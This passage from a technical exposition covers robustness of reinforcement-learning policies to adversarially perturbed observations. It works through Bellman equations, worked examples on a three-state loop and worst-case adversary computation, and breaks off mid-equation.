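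The proof makes two assumptions that are easy to overlook. One is that the kernel draws each reading afresh. Suppose instead that a single coin toss at the start decides whether the loop's sensor works properly for the whole run or shows the next state for the whole run. At any given step, the chance of a false reading is one half, just as it would be with a new toss every time. But the returns are very different. With a new toss at every step, an agent that follows the best policy from S1 soon gets a correct reading, moves to S2 and earns a unit at every step from then on. Its value $V$ satisfies

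$$V = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.99\,V,$$

so $V$ is about 99. With a single toss, half of the runs earn 100 and the other half earn nothing, which averages 50. Anyone who estimates a sensor's error rate and puts it into $T$ as fresh noise, when the real fault is a persistent one, could badly underestimate the damage. The remedy is to count the condition of the sensor as part of the true state. The readings are then independent again once the state is known.

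The other assumption is that the policy is memoryless. If the agent remembers what it saw, an early reading can influence many later actions, and the sum no longer splits by time step. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies finite-state controllers, which are policies with limited memory. For these, it is natural to alter the observation probabilities of the process and leave the policy unchanged. The paper looks for the largest alteration that keeps the loss of value below a chosen threshold. The alteration must "stick", meaning that it stays fixed once the adversary has chosen it, and it must not depend on the contents of the controller's memory. Under these conditions, the true state and the memory contents together form an ordinary Markov chain, so the policy can still be evaluated using a larger table with a row for each combination of the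 two.

### Renaming the states

Zhang and colleagues need only the disturbed policy for this part of their theory. Describing the disturbance as a change in the process requires further constructions and counterexamples, which are elementary derivations from the definitions, not theorems from their paper.

The simplest case is a one-to-one disturbance, in which each true state $s$ always appears as $\nu(s)$ and no two states appear the same. An altimeter that always reads 50 metres too high is an everyday example. The new process has the shown states as its states, with

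$$P'(\nu(s') \mid \nu(s), a) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R'(\nu(s), a, \nu(s')) = R(s, a, s').$$

Running $\pi$ in this process from $\nu(s)$ gives the same value as running $\pi_T$ in the original process from $s$. To check, write $W(s)$ for the value of $\pi$ at $\nu(s)$ in the new process. Its Bellman equation there is

$$W(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma W(s')\big].$$

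Since $\pi(a \mid \nu(s)) = \pi_T(a \mid s)$, this is the Bellman equation of $\pi_T$ in the original process. With a discount factor below 1, that equation has only one solution, so $W = V_{\pi_T}$.

For the always-next disturbance, the relabelled loop looks like this:

| Shown state | True state | If the agent stays | If the agent moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | S3 | reward 1, sees S1 again | reward 0, sees S2 |
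| S2 | S1 | reward 0, sees S2 again | reward 1, sees S3 |
| S3 | S2 | reward 1, sees S3 again | reward 0, sees S1 |

With the original best policy, the values here are 0 in S1, 0 in S2 and 100 in S3. They match the returns under this adversary from the true states S3, S1 and S2, respectively.

The definitions of $P'$ and $R'$ do not contain $\pi$, so the same relabelled process works for every policy. It can also be used for optimisation, since an agent that learned in the relabelled loop from the start would find the best response to this adversary. Renaming states is harmful only because the agent learned its policy under the old names. A drone trained with the faulty altimeter would fly well with it, and would probably have trouble after the altimeter was repaired.

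### When one reading can mean several states

Now suppose the adversary shows S2 when the true state is S1 or S2, and shows S3 correctly, which its limits allow. The formula for $P'$ no longer works, because it would assign two different sets of probabilities to the same shown state.

Suppose an agent always moves. Its true states repeat the cycle S1, S2, S3, while the readings repeat S2, S2, S3. When the current reading is S2, the next is S2 if the reading before it was S3, and S3 if the reading before it was S2. The next reading depends on that earlier reading as well as on the current reading and action, so the sequence of readings isn't Markov.

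Randomising can do the same even if no two states produce the same pattern of readings. If the agent that always moves uses the 10% sensor, starts in each state equally often, and now reads S2, the chance that it reads S3 next depends on its previous reading. If that reading was S1, the agent has probably moved from S1 to S2, and the chance is 89%. If it was S3, the agent must be in S1. Only S1 and S2 can appear as S2, and the agent cannot be in S2 because it would have come from S1, which never appears as S3. It therefore moves to S2 next, where the chance of reading S3 is only 10%.

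This is the general reason why Bordne and Biedenkapp describe a process with noisy observations as a POMDP. (There are harmless exceptions. If the merged states pay the same reward for each action and lead to the same readings with the same probabilities, the agent loses nothing by confusing them.)

The first equivalence still holds in all of these cases. With the merging adversary, the disturbed version of the best policy is to stay everywhere, which earns 0 from S1 and 100 from S2 and S3. A Bellman equation over true states gives these values. A Bellman equation over readings cannot, because it has to give the reading S2 a single value. Suppose that an engineer lets the agent explore with random actions and tabulates rewards and next readings. Behind a reading of S2, the true state is S1 half the time and S2 the other half. Staying therefore seems to pay 0.5 on average and always leads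 to another reading of S2, and the engineer's equation is

$$U(\text{S2}) = 0.5 + 0.99\, U(\text{S2}),$$

which gives 50. An agent that starts in S1 and follows the best policy will actually earn nothing. The even odds behind the 0.5 came from the exploring agent, which kept moving around the loop. An agent that always stays remains in whichever state it started in.

### Can the transition probabilities absorb the disturbance?

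Another option is to keep the true states and the designer's policy $\pi$, and put the disturbance into the transition kernel $P$. The aim is a substitute process in which an agent that sees the true state and follows $\pi$ does exactly as well as the deceived agent does in the real process.

For a single fixed policy, this is always possible. One kernel that does it is

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_T(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, b) \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

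with the expected reward $\sum_b \pi_T(b \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b)\, R(s,b,s')$. The right-hand side does not depend on $a$. Whatever the agent chooses, the world moves as if the disturbed policy had made the choice. Sun, Zheng and colleagues use the same sum as the state-to-state transition function of a policy.

A less drastic substitute is to model the false readings as faulty motors. In state $s$, the agent picks $a$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$. The motors carry it out with probability $\min\big(1, \pi_T(a \mid s)/\pi(a \mid s)\big)$. Otherwise they carry out an action $b$ that is more probable under $\pi_T$ than under $\pi$, drawn in proportion to the difference. The executed actions then have exactly the probabilities $\pi_T(\cdot \mid s)$. For the 10% sensor and the best policy, the motors fail one time in ten when the agent tries to leave S1, send it on to S1 one time in ten when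 it tries to stay in S3, and are reliable in S2.

But these motors match the sensor's effect only for the best policy. If the agent always moves, the sensor's errors never change its actions, so the motors would have to work perfectly. An attempt to leave S1 must therefore fail one time in ten or never, depending on what the policy would do in S2.

This is a real obstacle. In any process where the agent sees the true state, its next step from S1 depends on the policy's action in S1. In the disturbed process, the step depends on the policy's action in whatever state the agent sees, which may be a different one. With the always-next disturbance, two policies are enough to prove that no substitute process can match the returns of every policy:

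- Policy A moves in S1, stays in S2 and moves in S3. Under the disturbance, it stays in S1, moves in S2 and moves in S3. It earns 0 from every state.
- Policy B moves in S1, moves in S2 and stays in S3. Under the disturbance, it moves in S1, stays in S2 and moves in S3. It earns 100 from S1 and S2, and 99 from S3.

Suppose some process on the true states, with any transitions and rewards, gave both policies these returns. Under A, the value of S1 is the expected reward for moving in S1 plus 0.99 times an average of zeros. This value has to equal 0, so the expected reward is also 0. Policy B also moves in S1, so its value there is 0.99 times an average of numbers no larger than 100, which is at most 99. But B has to earn 100 from S1, so no such process exists.

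The relabelled process avoids this because the state it calls S2 has the same return as true S1, and the agent uses the right row of its policy there. Renaming can't achieve this when several true states share a reading or one true state produces several readings.

In work on attacks, the policy also appears in the transition probabilities. McMahan and colleagues observe that folding the policy into the adversary's environment makes these probabilities a product of $\pi$ and $P$. If the policy and the environment each have a linear structure, the combined transition is quadratic, so standard algorithms for linear problems don't apply directly. McMahan and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting each time step into smaller ones, so that each transition involves either the policy or the environment, but not both.

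Some control research does write observation errors directly into the dynamics. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (2021) includes an observation disturbance $\xi$ in the equation of motion and solves a max-min problem, in which the action maximises and the disturbance minimises

$$r(x,u) + \gamma V\big(f(x,u,\xi)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ the action and $f$ the resulting next state. The derivation assumes that the disturbance barely changes how strongly each action pushes the system, and the resulting policy is a function of $x$. The formula is convenient but seems to describe a different problem from the DOMDP. The worst disturbance in the paper acts partly through the system's drift, the part of its motion that doesn't depend on the action. It can therefore change the system's motion even when the agent ignores its readings, whereas a false reading in a DOMDP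 has no effect on such an agent.

### Why action noise is easier

Noise on actions raises none of these difficulties. We can absorb it into a new transition kernel that depends on the noise and the old kernel but not on the policy, so the same kernel works for every policy the agent might adopt.

Liu, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Sample-Efficient RL with Side Information about Latent Dynamics*, use this for worst-case noise as well. One of their examples is a robot that has to reach a certain room and has the building's floor plan. The plan serves as a simple deterministic model, and the real building behaves as if something replaced each of the robot's actions with another one, with probability at most $\eta$. The transition kernel absorbs this noise as before, and the reward does so in the same way:

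$$R'(s,a) = \sum_b \xi(b \mid s,a)\, R(s,b),$$

where $\xi(b \mid s,a)$ is the probability that $b$ replaces $a$, and $\xi(a \mid s,a) \ge 1-\eta$. Liu and colleagues assume that $\eta$ is below one half, and that the robot knows $\eta$ but not $\xi$. They prove that dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step, finds the policy with the best worst-case return.

The calculation at each step is simple. The worst noise replaces the chosen action with the least valuable one as often as it can. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of actually carrying out $a$, with worst-case noise afterwards, then

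$$V(s) = (1-\eta)\max_a Q(s,a) + \eta \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Liu and colleagues work with a fixed number of steps, but the same recursion applies to the discounted loop. With $\eta = 0.1$, every state has the value 90. In S1, for example, moving has $Q = 1 + 0.99 \times 90 = 90.1$ and staying has $Q = 0.99 \times 90 = 89.1$, and their weighted average is 90. The best policy is the same as without noise. The designer can find it state by state, because the noise in S1 works the same way whatever the agent does in S2.

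Whether an attacker changes the state that the victim sees or the action that it carries out, the victim executes a policy other than its own. Sun, Zheng and colleagues therefore propose to treat both as attacks on the policy, and argue that an agent that can withstand changes to its policy can withstand either kind. This is right for a fixed victim, but when the designer is still choosing the policy, it matters that the effect of an observation attack in $s$, unlike that of an action attack, depends on what the policy does in other states.

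### Evaluation carries over, optimisation does not

Once the policy and the disturbance are fixed, $\pi_T$ is an ordinary policy in an ordinary MDP. It has a Bellman equation, it can be simulated, and the standard results about fixed policies apply to it. Chen and colleagues deliberately limit their study of simulated robots to evaluation.

Qiaoben and colleagues use the equivalence to design an attack. They first use standard reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns as little as possible in the undisturbed process. Then they look for false readings that make the victim follow that policy as closely as possible. However, the permitted readings may not be enough to make the victim follow it exactly. In the loop, the worst policy stays in S1 and moves in S2 and S3. No permitted reading makes an agent with the best policy move in S2, so an agent that starts there keeps its 100.

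Ying and colleagues bound the loss from changed transition probabilities and the loss from changed observations. Both bounds grow with the gap between the policy's highest and lowest state values. The transition bound also contains the distance between the old and new transition probabilities, which the agent can't influence. The observation bound instead contains the distance between the policy's action probabilities at the true state and at the shown state, which a designer can reduce by changing the policy.

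Optimisation is harder even if the designer knows $T$ exactly. An ordinary solver finds the best policy for true states, which in the loop is to move in S1 and stay in S2 and S3. The designer then needs a policy $\pi$ for readings such that $T\pi$ equals that solution, but with the 10% sensor none exists. To always move in true S1, the agent has to move whenever it reads S1 or S2. To always stay in true S2, it has to stay whenever it reads S2 or S3. These requirements conflict when the reading is S2. The designer can choose only among policies of the form $T\pi$. The hardness result of McMahan and colleagues comes from this problem. Even against one fixed attack, finding a nearly optimal memoryless policy amounts to solving a POMDP.

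Ordinary methods can also make a policy much worse. Policy improvement, a standard procedure, calculates the value of each action in each state and switches the policy to the better action. Suppose the agent follows policy B, which moves in S1 and S2 and stays in S3, while the adversary always shows the next state. The disturbed values correctly rank staying (100) above moving (about 98) when the true state is S2. The agent already stays there because it sees S3. But an improvement step that ignores the disturbance changes the policy's entry for S2 from "move" to "stay". The agent uses that entry when the true state is S1, so it gets stuck in S1, and its return from there drops from 100 to 0.

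Dynamic programming solves robust MDPs under a condition known as rectangularity, which *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) sets out. The adversary's choice of transition probabilities for one state and action must not restrict its choices for any other. A single memoryless policy then achieves the best worst-case value from every starting state. In a robust MDP, the set of possible transition probabilities is the same for every policy, whereas in an SA-MDP, the set that the adversary can bring about depends on the policy. For example, if the agent moves in both S1 and S2, an adversary that can only confuse S1 with S2 cannot keep it in S1. If the designer switches S2 to "stay", which is the right action there, the adversary can keep the agent in S1 by making it perceive S2.

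The two theories also require different precautions. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), an SA-MDP agent is robust if its policy changes little between similar states. In a robust MDP, the agent chooses its action before the disturbance takes effect, so such a policy may offer no protection.

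## How are the disturbed return and value functions defined and computed?

For a fixed policy $\pi$ and a fixed kernel $T$, the disturbed policy $\pi_T$ is all a designer needs, besides the original process, to work out how well the agent will do. The disturbed value of a true state $s$ is the return that the agent can expect when the world starts in $s$ and the agent acts on shown states throughout. The disturbed action-value also fixes the first action:

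$$V_{\pi,T}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q_{\pi,T}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

Averaging the first of these over the distribution $\mu$ of starting states gives the disturbed return,

$$J(\pi,T) = \sum_s \mu(s)\, V_{\pi,T}(s).$$

Jarne Ornia and colleagues write it as $J(\langle \pi, T\rangle)$, the ordinary return of the disturbed policy.

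The rewards are still the true ones. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation and Spoofing*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) train small delivery aircraft to keep their distance from each other when their position reports may be false. They compute rewards from the true positions because collisions depend on where the aircraft actually are.

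### The Bellman equations

The return from $s$ is the first reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next true state. Averaging over the reading, the action and the next state, in that order, gives

$$V_{\pi,T}(s) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} T(\tilde{s} \mid s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{\pi,T}(s')\big].$$

The last term can be $V_{\pi,T}(s')$ because the kernel draws a fresh reading in $s'$ and the agent remembers nothing of the old one. The first two sums combine into the disturbed policy:

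$$V_{\pi,T}(s) = \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{\pi,T}(s')\big].$$

The same argument for the action-value gives

$$Q_{\pi,T}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_T(a' \mid s')\, Q_{\pi,T}(s',a')\Big].$$

These two equations are Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues, who state it for a deterministic adversary. They also note the link between the two functions:

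$$V_{\pi,T}(s) = \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\, Q_{\pi,T}(s,a).$$

In the equation for $V_{\pi,T}$, the disturbance appears once, in $\pi_T(a \mid s)$, because a false reading of $s$ can change the current action. Later readings matter too, but $V_{\pi,T}(s')$ already includes their effect. In $Q_{\pi,T}(s,a)$ the current action is given, so it makes no difference what the agent sees in $s$. The disturbance starts to matter in $s'$, where the agent has to choose again. (For an adversary that picks the most harmful reading in each state, a minimum over readings replaces the average in the equation for $V_{\pi,T}$.)

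With finitely many states, the equations have a direct solution. Let $P_{\pi_T}$ be the table of transition probabilities under the disturbed policy, and $r_{\pi_T}$ the list of expected rewards for one step:

$$P_{\pi_T}(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s) P(s' \mid s,a), \qquad r_{\pi_T}(s) = \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) R(s,a,s').$$

The Bellman equation then reads $V = r_{\pi_T} + \gamma P_{\pi_T} V$, and solving for $V$ gives

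$$V_{\pi,T} = (I - \gamma P_{\pi_T})^{-1}\, r_{\pi_T},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever $\gamma < 1$, and it equals $I + \gamma P_{\pi_T} + \gamma^2 P_{\pi_T}^2 + \dots$. Its entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the discounted number of visits to $s'$ that the agent can expect when it starts in $s$. The disturbed value is therefore the sum, over all true states, of the discounted visits to a state times the average reward for a step from there.

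### A sensor that is right nine times in ten

Suppose the loop's sensor shows the true state with probability 0.9 and each of the two wrong states with probability 0.05. The agent follows the policy that is best without disturbance, which is to move in S1 and stay in S2 and S3. In true S1, both false readings make it stay, so it makes the wrong choice one time in ten. In true S2, a false reading of S3 is harmless and only a reading of S1 makes it move, so it errs one time in twenty. The same is true of S3, with S2 as the harmless reading. The three Bellman equations are

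$$\begin{aligned}
V(\text{S1}) &= 0.9\,[1 + 0.99\,V(\text{S2})] + 0.1\,[0 + 0.99\,V(\text{S1})],\\
V(\text{S2}) &= 0.95\,[1 + 0.99\,V(\text{S2})] + 0.05\,[0 + 0.99\,V(\text{S3})],\\
V(\text{S3}) &= 0.95\,[1 + 0.99\,V(\text{S3})] + 0.05\,[0 + 0.99\,V(\text{S1})].
\end{aligned}$$

In matrix form,

$$P_{\pi_T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r_{\pi_T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0.95 \\ 0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

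The solution, with the action-values that follow from it, is:

| True state | Probability of staying | Probability of moving | $Q_{\pi,T}$ of staying | $Q_{\pi,T}$ of moving | $V_{\pi,T}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 93.88 | 94.93 | 94.82 |
| S2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 94.93 | 93.91 | 94.88 |
| S3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 94.91 | 93.88 | 94.85 |

Without noise, all three states have a value of 100. If each starting state is equally likely, the disturbed return is $J = 94.85$. The sensor is wrong 10% of the time but lowers the return by only about 5%, because half of the false readings in S2 and S3 do no harm and the agent is rarely in S1. An average visit lasts 1.1 steps in S1 and 20 steps in S2 or S3. In the long run, the agent spends an average of 1 of every 37 steps in S1 and 18 in each of the other two states.

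Solving three equations by hand takes a few minutes. For larger problems, the repeated substitution used for ordinary Bellman equations also works. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a first guess of zero, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 takes about 910 rounds.

$Q_{\pi,T}$ accounts for sensor errors at later steps, while the undisturbed $Q_\pi$ does not. In S1, $Q_\pi$ is 100 for moving and 99 for staying. Averaging these with the disturbed probabilities gives $0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 99 = 99.9$, which would be the value of S1 if the sensor were unreliable for one step and perfect afterward. If the sensor stays unreliable, the value is 94.82.

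### What a reading is worth

The values in the table are for true states, which the agent cannot observe. An agent whose display shows S1 can't assume its state has a value of 94.82, because it may not be in S1.

To sort this out, it helps to give the value function two arguments. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, do this for agents that choose actions from an internal summary of what they have seen. For a memoryless agent, the summary is just the current reading, and the value of acting on $\tilde{s}$ when the true state is $s$ becomes

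$$V_{\pi,T}(s,\tilde{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\, Q_{\pi,T}(s,a).$$

In the example, an agent that is in S1 but reads S2 stays in S1, which is worth 93.88. Averaging such values over the possible readings, with weights $T(\tilde{s} \mid s)$, gives $V_{\pi,T}(s)$. The value of a reading requires an average over the true states that could have produced it, and $T$ alone does not determine the weights for that average.

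In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proposed taking the weights from the agent's long-run behaviour. If $d(s)$ is the share of time that the agent spends in $s$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(s \mid \tilde{s}) = \frac{T(\tilde{s} \mid s)\, d(s)}{\sum_u T(\tilde{s} \mid u)\, d(u)}.$$

They defined the value of an observation as the average of $V(s)$ with these weights. That works when each state always produces the same observation, as in the examples they use for their negative results. With a noisy sensor, $V(s)$ already averages over all the readings that the agent might have received in $s$, so the formula ignores the action that follows from the reading it did receive. Singh and colleagues also define a second quantity, which averages action-values for the action that the policy chooses after that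 observation. This is the one to use here:

$$\sum_s \Pr(s \mid \tilde{s})\, V_{\pi,T}(s,\tilde{s}).$$

For the loop, $d$ is 1/37 for S1 and 18/37 for each of S2 and S3. The sensor is right nine times in ten, but the agent is so seldom in S1 that a reading of S1 is equally likely to come from any of the three states. The agent moves when it reads S1, so the value of that reading is the average of the three states' values for moving, which is 94.24. The values of reading S2 and S3 are 94.93 and 94.90.

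These numbers depend on when the agent takes the reading. If the three starting states are equally likely, a reading of S1 at the first step is right with probability 0.9 and is worth 94.83. The numbers also depend on the policy, so they are an unreliable guide to improving it. After a reading of S1 in the long run, staying once and then returning to the usual policy is worth 94.57, compared with 94.24 for moving. But if the policy were changed to "stay" on that reading, the agent would always stay. It would earn 100 from S2 and S3 but nothing from S1, and with equally likely starting states its return would fall from 94.85 to 66.67. The value of 94.57 was calculated for an agent that is rarely in S1, whereas under the new policy an agent that starts in S1 never leaves. Singh and colleagues observe that changing a policy changes both the values of the states and the mix of states behind each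 observation.

When an agent has a memory, a time-independent value of the true state alone is generally not well defined, as Baisero and Amato (2021) prove in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. The agent may act differently in the same state depending on what it remembers, and the probability of each memory depends on how long the agent has been running. For memoryless policies, the value is well defined under mild assumptions. The remedy, as for finite-state controllers, is to count the memory as part of the state. Hansen, Ögren and Ernst (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, show that the policy's own memory is enough, so there is no need to store the full history.

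### Being in a state and acting as if in it

A common mistake is to use $V_\pi(\tilde{s})$, the undisturbed value of the shown state, as a measure of how much harm it does to show $\tilde{s}$. But $V_\pi(\tilde{s})$ is the return of an agent that really is in $\tilde{s}$. The deceived agent is in $s$ and only takes the action that would suit $\tilde{s}$. If the deception lasts one step, the correct quantity is

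$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\, Q_\pi(s,a),$$

and if it continues, $Q_{\pi,T}$ takes the place of $Q_\pi$.

The loop shows how misleading $V_\pi(\tilde{s})$ can be. Under the best policy it is 100 for every state, so an attacker trying to minimise it has no reason to prefer one reading over another. Yet showing S2 when the true state is S1 reduces the agent's return by one unit each time, and eliminates the return entirely if it goes on forever. For an agent that always stays, the undisturbed values are 0 in S1 and 100 in S2 and S3, so an attacker minimising $V_\pi(\tilde{s})$ would show S1 whenever possible. This attack has no effect because the agent stays whatever it sees, even though the attacker would expect it to destroy the agent's whole return.

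Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to attacks that minimise $V$. They also found a subtler version of the mistake in an earlier attack by Pattanaik and colleagues, which followed the gradient of $Q(\tilde{s}, \pi(\tilde{s}))$ to find a harmful reading. For a deterministic policy, that expression equals $V_\pi(\tilde{s})$. The first argument should be the true state, as in $Q(s, \pi(\tilde{s}))$, and Zhang and colleagues report that the corrected attack was more successful.

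Their experiments with simulated walking robots suggest that the difference matters in practice. One widely used training algorithm, PPO, learns a value function but no action-value function, so the standard attack on its policies minimised $V(\tilde{s})$ instead. Against a policy for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, this attack barely changed the average total reward, from 4,620 to 4,589. For a humanoid robot, the reward rose slightly under attack, from 5,271 to 5,495. Zhang and colleagues then learned an action-value function for each frozen policy and minimised $Q(s, \pi(\tilde{s}))$, which cut the rewards to 914 for Walker2d and 1,036 for the humanoid. The change of objective may not explain the whole gap, since they also trained the new action-value function to vary smoothly with the action, which helps the attack's search.

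The mistake is still around. Zongo and colleagues assume that, with probability $R$, an adversary replaces an aircraft's picture of the surrounding traffic with a false one. Each entry may be wrong by up to a fixed amount, for example 60 metres in each position coordinate. Their one-step target for the policy's value is the average of

$$r + \gamma\big[(1-R)\,V_\pi(s') + R \min_{\tilde{s}} V_\pi(\tilde{s})\big],$$

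where $\tilde{s}$ ranges over the allowed false pictures of the next state $s'$. To avoid a costly search for the minimum, they approximate $V_\pi$ near $s'$ by a linear function. The adversary's best choice is then to shift every entry by its full allowance in whichever direction lowers the value:

$$\tilde{s} = s' - \kappa \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla V_\pi(s')\big),$$

with $\kappa$ the list of allowances and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry.

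Zongo and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate of $\min V_\pi(\tilde{s})$ is off by at most $\tfrac{1}{2} L \lVert\kappa\rVert_2^2$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient of $V_\pi$ changes. Their neural network has kinks at which no finite $L$ exists, so they also give a version of the bound for that case. The bound covers only the error from treating $V_\pi$ as linear, not the gap between $V_\pi(\tilde{s})$ and the value of acting on $\tilde{s}$ while in $s'$, which can be large however small the linearization error is.

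The same paper uses the correct one-step quantity elsewhere. One proposition bounds the loss from a single false reading in terms of how differently the policy acts on the true and false readings. A corollary extends this bound to the whole future, but it is stated for the target above, for which it is false. The always-staying agent in the loop is a counterexample. It acts the same on every reading, so the bound and its real loss are both zero. But if it starts in S3, where the adversary may show S1, the target is $1 + 0.99\,[(1-R) \times 100 + R \times 0] = 100 - 99R$ rather than 100. The proof adds up losses from wrong actions, so the corollary is better read as a bound on those losses.

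The training still helped in simulation. Aircraft trained against these false observations had almost no near-collisions when up to 35% of observations were false, and fewer than ordinarily trained aircraft at higher rates. But the approximation probably isn't a good model of the worst spoofer. Minimising $V_\pi(\tilde{s})$ makes the traffic look as dangerous as possible, which may only make an aircraft more cautious. A spoofer who wanted a collision would often do better to make it look as if there were no traffic nearby.

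### Estimating the values from runs

All the calculations so far require $T$, which the designer often doesn't know. The designer can still estimate the disturbed return by running the policy with the real sensor many times and averaging the discounted sum of rewards over the runs. Singh and colleagues point out that this method, Monte Carlo evaluation, follows directly from the definition of value and doesn't need the Markov property. It also works when sensor faults persist for a whole run, provided the faults occur as often in the trial runs as they will in use.

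Averaging over runs introduces sampling error, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* gives this as a reason to prefer an exact calculation. In the noisy loop, the return of a single run has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so a hundred runs give the average to within about 0.16. That is easily enough to distinguish 95 from 100, but distinguishing S1's 94.82 from S2's 94.88 would take well over ten thousand runs from each state. The runs also have to be long enough, because in this example stopping after 100 steps could miss up to 36.6 units of return, compared with at most 0.004 after 1,000 steps.

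The designer can estimate $J(\pi,T)$ from the rewards alone. Estimating $V_{\pi,T}(s)$ for individual states also requires a record of the true states, which a simulator can provide. With that record, the designer can use temporal-difference learning, or TD(0), which is quicker than waiting for whole runs to finish. After each step, TD(0) moves the estimate for the previous state towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the current estimate for the new state. On true states, this converges to $V_{\pi,T}$ under standard conditions, because the true states of a memoryless agent form a Markov chain.

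If the designer has only the readings, TD(0) still converges, but generally to the wrong values. Singh and colleagues give an example in which two observations both lead, without reward, to the same ambiguous third one. A reward of 2 reliably follows if the sequence began with the first observation, but not if it began with the second. TD(0) gives both the same value because it updates each one using only the next reward and the value of the next observation, which are the same in both cases. In the noisy loop, the errors are small. Solving the corresponding equations gives 94.01 for a reading of S1, where the correct value is 94.24, and 94.93 for both other readings.

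The error can be much larger. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) exactly solves a small control problem in which the agent observes one variable while a hidden one affects it. At the best memoryless policy, TD(0) on the observed variable estimated the curvature of the value function at 16.7, fifteen times the true value of 1.11. A learner that used these estimates drifted away from that policy, towards one with a 35% higher control cost. Estimates based on the full state removed the bias, and so did looking further ahead before relying on an estimated value. The problem has a hidden variable instead of a false reading, but the error has the same cause, which is that one observation stands for several true states.

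## How is the worst disturbance for a given policy found?

The calculations so far use a kernel $T$ that is known or that the designer can at least run. An adversary picks the kernel after studying the policy, and the designer needs to know how low it can push the return. For a fixed memoryless policy $\pi$, the worst-case value of a true state is

$$\underline{V}_\pi(s) = \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}_B} V_{\pi,T}(s).$$

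The worst disturbance for a given policy can be found without searching through every allowed adversary, because the adversary can choose its reading for each state separately, provided it takes account of where the agent will go next. This avoids a search that can be very large. A process with 20 states and five allowed readings in each has $5^{20}$ deterministic adversaries, about 95 trillion.

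### Choosing one reading at a time

Zhang and colleagues use an operator, a rule that turns one list of guessed values into another:

$$(\mathcal{L}V)(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

For each true state $s$, the rule computes the value of the agent's response to every reading in $B(s)$, assuming the guess $V$ is right about the next state, and keeps the lowest. Randomising wouldn't help the adversary, since a random choice between readings gives an average of these values, which is never below the lowest.

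Applying the rule brings any two guesses closer together. Take guesses $U$ and $W$, and let $\tilde{s}_W$ be the reading that gives the minimum in state $s$ under $W$. The adversary could also show $\tilde{s}_W$ under $U$, so $(\mathcal{L}U)(s)$ is no larger than what that reading gives under $U$. The rewards cancel, which leaves

$$(\mathcal{L}U)(s) - (\mathcal{L}W)(s) \;\le\; \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}_W) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[U(s') - W(s')\big] \;\le\; \gamma \max_{u} |U(u) - W(u)|.$$

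Swapping $U$ and $W$ gives the same bound for the opposite difference, so applying $\mathcal{L}$ once shrinks the largest gap between two guesses to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Such an operator is called a contraction. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, exactly one list of values satisfies $V = \mathcal{L}V$, and applying $\mathcal{L}$ repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess.

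That list, denoted $V^\circ$, is the worst-case value. For any allowed kernel $T$, one step under $T$ followed by $V^\circ$ from the next state on is worth at least $V^\circ(s)$, because $\mathcal{L}$ takes the minimum over one-step results. Repeating the argument for more steps under $T$ gives, in the limit, $V_{\pi,T}(s) \ge V^\circ(s)$ for every $s$. The adversary that always shows the minimising reading achieves equality in every state. The same deterministic adversary is therefore worst from every starting state, so the designer can find it without knowing where the agent will start.

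### The calculation on the loop

Zhang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. It starts with a value of 0 for every state, then goes through the states in turn, replacing each value with the minimum above. It repeats this process until every value changes by less than a chosen threshold in a single pass.

Suppose that the adversary can confuse only S1 and S2 with each other, so $B(\text{S1}) = B(\text{S2}) = \{\text{S1}, \text{S2}\}$ and $B(\text{S3}) = \{\text{S3}\}$. The agent again follows the best undisturbed policy (move in S1, stay in S2 and S3). The worst-case values satisfy

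$$\begin{aligned}
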